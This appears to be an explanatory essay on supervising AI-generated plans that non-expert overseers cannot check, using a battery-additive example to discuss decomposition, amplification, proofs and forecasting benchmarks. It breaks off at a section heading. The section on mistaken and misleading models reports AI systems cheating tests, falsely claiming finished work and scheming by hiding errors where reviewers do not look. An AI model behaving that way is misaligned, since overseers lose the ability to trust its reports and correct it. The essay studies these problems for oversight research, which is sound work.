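# Supervising AI Plans in Technical Fields the Supervisor Cannot Check

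## What it means to supervise a plan one cannot check

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. One of its harder problems is supervising plans in technical fields. A language model can propose a series of chemistry experiments or a clinical trial design, but the people who must approve or reward the proposal often cannot tell whether it will work. Researchers have proposed several ways to help them and have tested many of these on exam questions and mathematics, where somebody already knows the answer.

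A *plan* is a proposed sequence of actions and the claims about the world that its success depends on. The *overseer* is the person or group who approves, rejects or rewards what the model proposes. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the overseer is a manager at a battery company who has never studied electrochemistry. A model proposes to find an additive that makes the company's cells last longer. It will use computer simulation to pick 40 candidates from 20,000 molecules, mix each into the electrolyte (the liquid that carries ions between a cell's electrodes) of small test cells, run those cells hot for six weeks to age them quickly, and use the best additive in full-size cells. The model predicts that cells with this additive will last 1,300 charge cycles instead of 1,000. The manager must approve or reject the plan without being able to follow the chemistry.

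*Ground truth* is the correct answer or actual outcome used to score a judgement, in this case the number of cycles the cells last. *Labelled data* are examples from the field with a known answer or outcome. The company has 300 of them, all past additive trials in which its engineers measured how long the cells lasted. *Unlabelled data* are examples without a known outcome, such as the 20,000 molecules, or plans that nobody ever carried out. A model can still learn from them through *self-supervised training*, in which it predicts parts of its data from other parts, with no labels from people. A language model does this when it predicts the next word of a text, and a chemistry model can do it by filling in a hidden piece of a molecule. The chemistry model may learn a good deal about which molecules behave alike, but the molecules alone do not include any measurements of battery life.

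*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when a full evaluation takes too long to repeat often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want a result that would please a user who had inspected it for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper suggests showing the robot its true score on a small fraction of its attempts and letting it work out from the rest which of these signals predict that score. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) is more concerned with the supervisor's ability than with the time supervision takes. It looks for ways to provide labels, rewards or critiques that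 stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. It studies this by *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts score the result afterwards.

### Four reasons a plan resists checking

The manager's first problem is that she lacks the knowledge to check the plan, and an expert can only sometimes supply it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), discusses a hypothetical model that predicts biological processes in detail but cannot explain them. Such a model could design a drug whose safety no specialist could judge from the design.

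Checking a plan may be possible but too expensive. An electrochemist might be able to assess all 40 candidates in three months, but the company may not want to pay for three months of work every time a model proposes a plan.

The manager also has to wait for results. At two charge cycles a day, 1,300 cycles take 650 days, and an electrochemist would have to wait just as long. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for benefits across a population.

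Some harm is also permanent. In most fields people recover from bad judgements by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A test cell that fails in the laboratory does little harm, but a hundred thousand faulty cells in customers' homes could do harm that cannot be undone. Amodei and colleagues raise the same concern about learning systems that explore by trial and error, since a badly chosen action can destroy the system or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

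Distinguishing these obstacles is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. Hiring the electrochemist addresses the lack of expertise but does not shorten the 650 days. A small pilot limits the damage, but the manager still has to know what to measure.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than an answer

Unlike an exam answer, a plan is not yet right or wrong when it is written, because whether it works depends on later events that even experts can only partly predict. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which tabulates the results, gives a fall in the overall score of 1.98 points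 for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. The model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness beforehand (6.00 to 4.83) and lower afterwards (4.13 to 4.78), though the later difference was not significant when counted per idea.

Although the later scores are still opinions, they come from reviewers who had seen results. A newer model might well have better ideas, but reviewers would still have to speculate about them until the work was done.

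The steps of a plan also depend on one another. Suppose the battery plan rests on four claims: the simulation ranks molecules well enough to put a good one among the 40, six weeks of heat approximate two years of ordinary use, small cells behave like full-size ones, and the additive does no other damage. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. A manager who found each claim convincing on its own could easily miss that. An error in one step can also cause errors in the next. If heat is a poor substitute for aging, the six-week test will select whichever additive does best in heat, and the full-size trial will spend two years testing the wrong molecule.

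Agreement between tests can also mislead. Suppose the simulation and the heat test would each pass a useless additive one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will pass it one time in 25. If both fail to detect the same side reaction, both may pass it one time in five, and the second test has added nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) puts this problem near the centre of its argument about AI-run safety research, where ten papers that reach the same reassuring conclusion are weak evidence if they all rest on one unexamined assumption.

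Finally, a plan can fail because of what it leaves out. The additive might release gas when a charged cell sits in a hot car, and the plan contains no storage test. Every sentence in the plan could be true, and an overseer who reads it line by line will not find the fault because it is an omission. A manager without training in electrochemistry does not know that cells can swell, and so will not notice that the test is missing.

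### Mistaken models and misleading ones

A model may be wrong about the additive in good faith, or it may present the plan as better than its own information supports. Bowman and colleagues want oversight to cover both models that know things people do not and models that intentionally mislead. The extreme form of intentional misleading is *scheming*, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

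For the overseer, an honest model and a misleading one differ mainly in where their errors lie. An honest model's errors should fall wherever the chemistry is difficult, and asking the model about its doubts may reveal some of them. A misleading model puts its errors where nobody is looking, and what it says about its doubts is little help in finding them.

Bowkis and colleagues argue, however, that an honest model can come to resemble a misleading one without anyone intending to deceive. If a developer trains a model on human approval, and people approve some wrong outputs because they look right, training removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Some of the remaining errors will also be of kinds that people rarely make and so rarely look for. They imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it.

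The paper also cites lapses that fall between honest error and scheming. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. *Reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the overseer did not intend, is enough to explain both behaviors without a hidden objective.

The argument is about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, where an overconfident conclusion could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. The risk is lower in battery chemistry, because a bad additive eventually causes detectable problems in a cell, and the company can usually make sure this happens in a laboratory.

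### Training a planner and approving one plan

Overseers judge plans either to train a model or to decide whether to approve a plan, and different errors matter in each case. In training, the developer needs thousands of judgements, each used as a reward or as a preference between two proposals. A few careless judgements do little harm if their errors are random, but a consistent bias does a great deal of harm because the model learns it. In approval, the reviewer is judging a single plan and needs to catch it if it is disastrous, which even a reviewer who is right on average may fail to do.

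In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two ways review can fall short. One is low throughput, where the budget does not cover enough judgements. The other is high latency, where the judgements arrive too late; a reward that arrives after 650 days is an extreme case. High latency delays an agent that is waiting for permission, and it also makes training less effective if the model keeps learning before its scores arrive.

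The overseer can also evaluate the process that produced the plan, as the manager does when she asks how the model's last ten proposals turned out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes this from evaluating the output itself and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, a person with some help can supervise a system that is better at the work than they are. Leike's 2022 essay supports the claim with examples from several domains. Computers can quickly check solutions to a large class of problems called NP, but most computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never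 play in, and people who could not build a smartphone can choose a good one.

His most interesting example is academic review, since one would expect the claim to fail in research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77 percent of the decisions to accept or reject. This is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong. More importantly for supervising plans, most of those papers report experiments that their authors had already run, while a plan reports none.

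Leike himself lists exceptions, and the battery plan resembles several of them. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a product works without laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer must judge code without running it. The manager must likewise judge the battery plan without such feedback until somebody builds a cell.

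In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He argues that people draw this intuition from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anybody can write one, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

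One commenter on the post replied that an overseer does not need to handle every program, because she can send back any that does not obviously halt and ask for a plainer one. This seems right, and it means the manager only has to recognise good support for a plan and can refuse plans that lack it. The drawback, as Leike concedes, is that she will reject sound plans that the model cannot justify to her. Some claims in the battery plan also have no plainer version. The claim "this lasts two years", for example, can ultimately be supported only by waiting two years.

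A second reply concerns flaws that somebody points out. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it, once another model has named the line and the input that triggers it. Likewise, a manager told that the additive releases gas in the heat could have an engineer warm a few charged cells and look. Wentworth doubts that this carries over to an adversary, who would search for flaws that a reviewer cannot recognise even after an explanation, and he offers the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence. His opponent in the thread answers that laypeople can fairly easily understand entries to a contest for deceptive computer code once they are explained, and asks for examples that they cannot. The thread does not settle the matter. Another commenter notes that repairing one named problem after another never establishes that none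 remain, which is probably the more serious point for an overseer.

So the claim holds for some parts of a plan and fails for others, and the overseer can make it hold for more of them. Wei points out that work done in advance makes checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests does for code. The company's 300 past trials could help in a similar way. But help has limits, and Carlsmith finds it hard to see how it could enable average crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic than ever about alignment as a whole when he wrote *Alignment is not solved* (2026). But he reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, after his team had spent a good part of 2025 on them.

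### Oversight as a matter of degree

Shlegeris thinks discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that people could never understand. He considers the more central case to be a model that takes a great many actions, any one of which people would understand if they spent long enough on it. Scalable oversight then aims to get better judgements from the same amount of human time, or equally good judgements from less time.

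If the manager can pay an outside electrochemist for 100 hours a month and the model submits 50 plans, each plan gets two hours. That may be enough to catch a molecule that reacts with the electrolyte, but too little to notice the missing storage test. A method that let the electrochemist find the omission in two hours instead of ten would be valuable, even though the electrochemist could always have found it with more time. The manager might also do better with five plans at 20 hours each. Shlegeris raises the same possibility for training, where developers may want far fewer labels of much higher quality if large models learn efficiently from few examples.

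He grants that some actions are so subtle that no budget would be enough to check them, and for those "too expensive" and "impossible" mean the same thing. His account fits best when checking is too expensive, and it also fits when the supervisor lacks knowledge but can hire an expert. It fits less well when the outcome takes time to appear. Twenty hours of review give the manager a better forecast of how the cells will age, but she still has to decide what to do before the 650 days are up.

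## Breaking a plan into claims and choosing a check for each

The battery manager cannot judge her plan as a whole, but she can check parts of it without knowing electrochemistry. She can have a model list every claim that must be true for the plan to work, then look for the strongest check available for each one before she has to decide.

Some research systems already take proposals apart this way. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, includes a prompt that instructs GPT-5.4 to break a hypothesis and its experimental plan into minimal claims that can be checked one at a time. The benchmark uses these claims to confirm that each proposal faithfully reflects the paper it came from, which is easier than determining whether the proposal would work. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating models that propose and review scientific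 hypotheses, attempts the harder task. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a reviewing model divides a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, rewords each so that it makes sense on its own, and judges them separately. When it finds a false one, it assesses whether the hypothesis depends on it. The manager needs to do the same when she finds a false claim in a plan. If the plan quotes the wrong price for a solvent, she can correct the price, but if heat is a poor substitute for aging, the plan fails.

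Next she needs to know which checks to trust most. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks by whether passing means the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass with a false claim. Formal proofs rank highest, followed by tests that execute the work, then simulations and physical measurements. Citations rank in the middle. Expert judgement ranks below them because a system can mislead an expert, and a model's opinion of its own work ranks last. The ranking measures independence from the system under review, so an experienced electrochemist may still be more useful to the manager than a real citation that does not quite support the claim.

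The table below breaks the battery plan into claims and gives a check for each. In this example, the hot test runs at 65 °C, and the model relies on the rule of thumb that the speed of aging doubles with every 10 °C rise.

| Claim | Best check before approval | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| If the rule holds, six weeks at 65 °C equal about 672 days at 25 °C | Calculation: 42 days × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | Whether the rule holds |
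| Cells with the new additives follow the rule | Cheap experiment: age a few cells at 45, 55 and 65 °C | Whether they also follow it at 25 °C |
| The 40 candidates survive the cell's voltage | Simulation | Whether the simulation is accurate for such molecules |
| The candidates do not react with other materials in the cell | Known literature | Reactions that nobody has reported |
| Small cells age like full-size ones | Expert judgement | Whether the expert's experience covers these additives |
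| Charged cells release no gas in a hot car (missing from the plan) | Cheap experiment: warm a few charged cells | Gas that builds up over months |
| Full-size cells last 1,300 cycles | None, because only the final outcome settles it | The answer, for 650 days |

The plan originally claimed that six weeks of heat approximate two years of use. That claim splits into a multiplication that the manager can do on paper and a rule about chemistry that she cannot judge. The multiplication is correct, and that could easily reassure her more than it should. Ding and colleagues describe this as a recurring failure in the literature, where the best-checked claim makes the weaker ones beside it seem more credible. They recommend asking which check actually covered each claim.

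The table also helps in allocating the electrochemist's hours. The claim about small cells is essential and rests only on an expert's judgement, so it deserves more of that time than the voltage claim, which a simulation can at least screen. The method's main weakness is that it can miss claims. The row about gas is in the table only because somebody thought of it, and a model that left storage out of the plan may well leave it out of the list.

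### Building a judgement from sub-questions

Sorting claims helps only if somebody can then judge them and combine the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to do both, called *iterated amplification*, for tasks too large for one person to judge.

A person receives a question and asks a copy of the model a sub-question that would help her answer it. She does this several times, then combines the answers into one of her own. The developers train the model to produce that final answer without the sub-questions. The improved model gives better sub-answers, so the person can handle slightly harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. At first the model answers at random, so it starts by learning the simple answers she can give without help. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she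 picks sub-questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training examples. If everything goes well, the trained model approximates a very large team of copies of her.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system, whose real results take ten years to appear. The person asks which design is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong. The question about usefulness then breaks into smaller ones about particular routes, likely ridership and delays. This process doesn't have to be efficient, because the combined answer from ten copies of the model is a better training target than one copy's answer even if it is only 10 percent better. The person is still needed because combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much extra waiting a cheaper system would justify.

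In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five much simpler algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. In another, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to some item, and the model must find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. The decomposition splits 20 applications into two steps, finding the result of 10 and then the result of 10 more from there. Models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

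However, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person in all five tasks, and the simplest questions received correct answers automatically. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. In the battery plan, the closest equivalent to an automatic correct answer is a measurement, and the manager has to pay for each one.

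Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested people instead of algorithms. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about movie reviews without seeing the review or the other steps. They told true claims from false ones better than chance when they had one or two levels of argument to judge, but not when they had no supporting steps, so judging steps separately can catch some bad arguments. But anyone can follow a sentence about a film, and most of the participants probably could not have judged a single step of an argument about electrolytes.

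### Where splitting fails

Small errors in judging individual claims add up quickly across a plan. Suppose a plan rests on ten claims, and the manager's helpers judge each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. The probability that they judge all ten correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, they would have to judge each claim correctly about 99.5 percent of the time.

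The effect of these errors depends on how the manager uses the judgements. If she rejects any plan with a claim that looks false, she will reject 40 percent of the plans whose ten claims are all true. A plan with one false claim gets through only if her helpers miss that claim and accept the other nine, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Under this rule, errors therefore lead mainly to the rejection of sound plans, many of which she could rescue by rechecking each rejected claim. The 3 percent figure holds only if the false claim is on the list and the helpers' errors are independent.

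An old experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, shows the decline. The group had GPT-3 work through nested arithmetic problems in steps. Accuracy fell from 66 percent with one level of nesting to 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. Splitting the problems still helped, since the model scored 15, 4 and 2 percent when it answered directly. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but a chain in which every step must be right will still be less reliable than any one of its steps.

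Other errors lie in how the parts combine. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes summarising whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. The results often read like lists of events, and the paper notes that important information may be spread so thinly over many passages that no single passage gives a reason to mention it. A battery plan has the same problem when two additives are each harmless alone but react with each other. If one reviewer clears the new additive and another clears the existing electrolyte, nobody is assigned to check what happens when they are mixed.

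Splitting up a plan can also leave people without the context they need. In *Solving math problems by relay*, programmers worked in turn on a shared problem for ten minutes each. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and a few times spending all ten minutes reading. They made good progress when the previous programmers had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This suggests separating claims that can be understood on their own and keeping together those that a reviewer can only understand as a group.

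The most basic limit of splitting a plan into smaller questions is that they may be no easier for the manager to answer. "Does this molecule break down at 4.3 volts?" is short and precise, but she still can't answer it. Splitting reduces the work in each judgement, which helps when review takes too much work. It helps with missing knowledge only if the questions eventually reach something she can look up, calculate or measure.

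### What a proof or a simulation leaves open

A formal proof is the strongest check in the ranking, and chemists have begun to try it outside mathematics. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents write scientific arguments in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The agent proposes a mathematical model with its assumptions and derives an answer. After Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion and approves or rejects them.

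They tried this on four small problems, including how fast a cup of coffee cools and how many fish live in a simulated lake. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all four. The proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, of which the scientist had to read between 16 and 97. That is much less to read, but the remaining lines are the ones that require knowledge of the subject, and the scientist had to read them as Lean code. The problems were also familiar enough for a scientist to recognise a bad assumption, and the experiment did not test whether someone in the manager's position could do so.

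One of the problems shows how a proof can expose an omission. Somebody draws ten black balls from a box of 50, and the agent must predict the color of the next. An informal derivation can easily leave out the assumption that nobody puts the balls back. That assumption has to appear in a Lean proof, because the conclusion does not follow without it. A formal version of the battery plan might likewise force the model to state that small cells age like full-size ones. But a proof that the cells last 1,300 cycles does not need to mention gas, so it would not reveal that the plan lacks a storage test.

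A proof also cannot turn past results into a general law. Medvedev and colleagues point out that no amount of data logically implies a scientific theory, so the agent must add an assumption, such as a probability model that connects the data to new cases. Nothing certain about a new additive follows from the 300 past trials unless somebody assumes that it resembles the old ones in the relevant respects, which is a judgement about chemistry.

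A simulation has the same limitation, because it calculates what would happen if its equations and inputs were correct. Many fast simulations now use a *surrogate*, a model trained to imitate a slower calculation or a set of measurements. Ding and colleagues warn that a surrogate's confidence reflects its record on cases like its training data. It may give a wrong answer with high confidence for an unfamiliar kind of molecule, and the confidence figure won't reveal the error. If most of the 20,000 molecules resemble the surrogate's training data but the 40 winners do not, the manager should have someone recalculate several winners by the slower method before she relies on the ranking.

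If a test cell lasts in a physical experiment, that proves only that this cell lasted under these conditions, not that the model's explanation of why is correct. Ding and colleagues note that an agent can follow a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still explain it with an unsupported mechanism. The explanation matters to the company because the next plan will probably build on it.

### Strong and weak checks across the stages of research

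Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, mostly in AI research, to see what an outside reviewer could verify. They found the strongest checks in the middle of the process, where agents write and run code and a reviewer can compare the output with a known result. Checks were weaker at the beginning, when a system decides what is worth studying, and at the end, when it decides whether a result is real. Although 83 percent of the systems had released their code, only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Only 38 percent reported any method for checking that an idea was new.

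Nine systems used their results to choose the next step, but only one, CAMEO, used an outside measurement to guide that choice. CAMEO is a materials laboratory that predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and some of the coding involved judgement. A second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on 90 percent of the labels for released materials but 60 percent of the labels for novelty checks. A chemistry company can measure its cells, so its mid-process checks should be at least as good. It has no similar advantage when deciding whether an additive is worth two years of testing.

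Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the whole research process. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

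The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their results. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

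The agents had abandoned their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A checker who reran each experiment would have found little wrong, because the error was in the conclusion the agent drew from them. A supervisor who verifies each claim separately can miss this kind of error unless one of the claims is that the experiments are enough to support the conclusion.

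The result warrants caution because the study covers two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have favored their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, although that agent found and used real data. They plan to test stronger models.

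The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But the reviewers buried the serious faults among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but this doesn't show that it had good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

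## Using past results and partial expert labels to forecast whether a plan will work

No check can settle in advance whether full-size cells will last 1,300 cycles, but the manager can ask for a forecast. She can find out how far to trust the forecaster by testing it on the company's 300 past additive trials, whose results are already known. That is enough trials for a rough test.

### Turning past trials into forecasts

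Each record should contain the plan as it stood before the trial (the molecule, its concentration, the type of cell, the temperature) and the lifetime that the engineers measured. It must exclude comments added later, since a note such as "repeat at a higher dose" reveals the result. The records must also include failed and abandoned trials. If the engineers filed only their successes, a forecaster would learn that most additives work.

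The forecaster can be a statistical model fitted to these results or a language model that reads them in its prompt. A chemistry model already trained on the 20,000 untested molecules may need fewer measured trials to predict battery life from a molecule's structure.

The company then gives the forecaster the oldest 240 trials and holds back the latest 60. It splits them by date because chemists tend to test similar molecules together. A random split would leave many of the 60 with a close match among the 240, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they will be on the next plan. Published results may also be in a language model's training data, or the model may find them online, so unpublished results make the best test.

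Suppose that 12 of the 60 additives extended battery life by at least 10 percent, and that the forecaster gives each additive a probability of doing so. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Somebody who knew only the overall success rate would answer 20 percent every time and score 0.16. Suppose the forecaster gives 70 percent to ten additives, of which seven succeed, and 10 percent to the other 50, of which five succeed. It scores 0.11, so it has learned something useful from the records.

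This forecaster is also *calibrated*, meaning that additives with a 70 percent forecast succeed about 70 percent of the time. The manager needs calibration to weigh a forecast against the cost of a two-year trial. But seven successes in ten additives are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, so a test of this size will detect gross overconfidence but little else.

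Good scores on past trials are also weak evidence about a plan that lies outside the range of the data. If the best of the 300 additives reached 1,150 cycles, the records contain no example of the result the new plan is supposed to achieve. Most of the company's results may also come from additives that were easy to make and test. As a safeguard, the manager can hold back a whole family of molecules, forecast its results from the other families, and see how much the score worsens. If the forecasts for that family fail, the manager should treat a forecast for any new family as a guess and pay for a small experiment instead.

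### Forecasting hidden laboratory results

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested how well AI agents forecast experiments without past results of the same kind. They built 100 public tasks from 85 papers in Nature Portfolio journals and 16 private tasks from unpublished laboratory work. In one task, 13 versions of a reaction differ only in an additive, and the agent must rank them by how much product each yields. The agent has eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but is not allowed to look up the study or use results from similar experiments. The measurements are in a separate grading program that the agent cannot access.

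The score is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the measured one:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of candidates, and d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured rank. This form applies when no two candidates tie. A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose a forecaster ranks five additives, placing the best third and the third-best first, and swapping the last two. The squared differences add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5.

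The best result on the public tasks was slightly below that. Tu and colleagues tested thirteen configurations, each combining a model, its software and a level of reasoning effort. Average scores, adjusted for the tasks each configuration completed, ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, but it was scored on only 44 of the 100 tasks because its provider's filter for biological risk blocked most of the others. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. The median across all scored runs was 0.40. At a score of about 0.40, the agents put 64 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

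A manager with 40 candidates could use a forecaster like this to decide which to test first, but not to skip the tests.

Two of the private tasks concern battery electrolytes. A laboratory dissolved the same lithium salt in different solvents and measured how well each solution conducts ions. All thirteen configurations ranked the ten solutions almost perfectly, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. The laboratory also measured the electrochemical window of eight solutions, the range of voltages each can withstand without breaking down. The twelve configurations with a score on this task ranged from −0.55 to 0.07, and on average they did worse than random guessing. One task with eight solutions is little evidence, and these were plain solvents without additives. Still, the battery plan depends on the 40 candidates withstanding the cell's voltage, and a model's good record on conductivity would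 not be a reason to trust its forecast of whether they will.

The configurations also made similar mistakes. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.52 on average and with the measurements at only 0.33. One cause is that they often ranked candidates by some number in the procedure, such as temperature or concentration. Where the candidates differed in such a number, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed it almost exactly, but only 11 percent of the measured rankings did. This probably does less harm in everyday work, because the experts who built the public tasks had avoided comparisons in which the outcome rises or falls with one condition. The average of the rankings still scored higher than a typical single submission. But if five models agree on an additive, that gives the manager less evidence than five independent opinions would.

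More computation did not produce detectably better forecasts. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long as at medium effort and cost about five times as much, yet its average score was 0.409. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was a gain of 0.031. In the 317 runs where the agent revised its forecast after its first complete ranking, the average change in score was close to zero.

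The quantity that the agent chose to calculate mattered more. One task asked for a ranking of eight light-emitting molecules by the share of absorbed light they re-emit. All thirteen configurations spent hours on quantum-chemical calculations. Five runs ranked the molecules by how they lose energy before they can emit light, and these scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly they emit, and these scored between −0.50 and 0.17. The manager could not follow either calculation, but she can ask why the calculated quantity should determine battery life and then check the answer with the electrochemist.

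Tu and colleagues gave each of 29 subfields one public task and chose the other 71 for scientific quality, computing requirements and "informative difficulty", which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs. So 0.478 does not estimate how well a model would forecast a typical experiment, and the selection may also have affected how Astra compares with the other models. Nobody used model scores to choose the private experiments. On those tasks, the eleven configurations with at least nine scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.41, which suggests the selection does not explain most of the difficulty. Twelve of the thirteen configurations still beat random guessing.

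The manager's forecaster would have one advantage over these agents because it could learn from 300 results of the same kind. She can use the 60 trials she held back to test whether that is enough.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

A forecaster that is usually wrong can still be useful if it can tell when it is likely to be right, but the agents in *Science Prediction Universe* mostly could not. In 63 reports, the agent stated the score it expected. The median expected score was 0.61, the median actual score was 0.49, and the two were barely correlated across reports (0.13). Agents typically tested how their ranking changed when they adjusted the weights in their calculation, but not whether the calculation measured the right thing.

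In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) put 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology to 15 language models without web access and to specialists in each subfield. They wrote the questions from papers that appeared after March 2025. The models answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and the specialists about 20 percent. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those Tu and colleagues tested, so the comparison with people may have changed since.

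The specialists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5 percent of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. Since the specialists were right on only a fifth of the questions overall, they cannot have given the highest rating to more than about a fifth of them.

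The models did better, however, on the questions the *specialists* had rated predictable. This may be the study's most useful result for the manager, because an electrochemist who forecasts no better than the model may still be able to tell her which of its forecasts to believe, and a rating from 1 to 5 takes much less time than a full review. The electrochemist could also write background notes for the model. Experts' notes raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

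People seem to do worse when they score a whole research project in advance. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers scored research ideas before and after other researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. The earlier and later scores were mostly weakly correlated. For the language model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

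The human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness were more stable, each changing by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, but the weak correlations suggest that the scores of individual ideas rose and fell. A funder who relied on the early scores would have had the right expectation for the human ideas as a group but little help in choosing among them.

Disagreement between reviewers probably explains some of the mismatch. Different people gave the later scores, with only four or five reviews per project, and they weighed faults that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. The reviewers also had to score every idea, whereas the specialists in *SciPredict* could mark an outcome as unpredictable. The manager could ask the electrochemist both how likely the additive is to work and how well anyone could predict that.

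### Forecasting while the plans change

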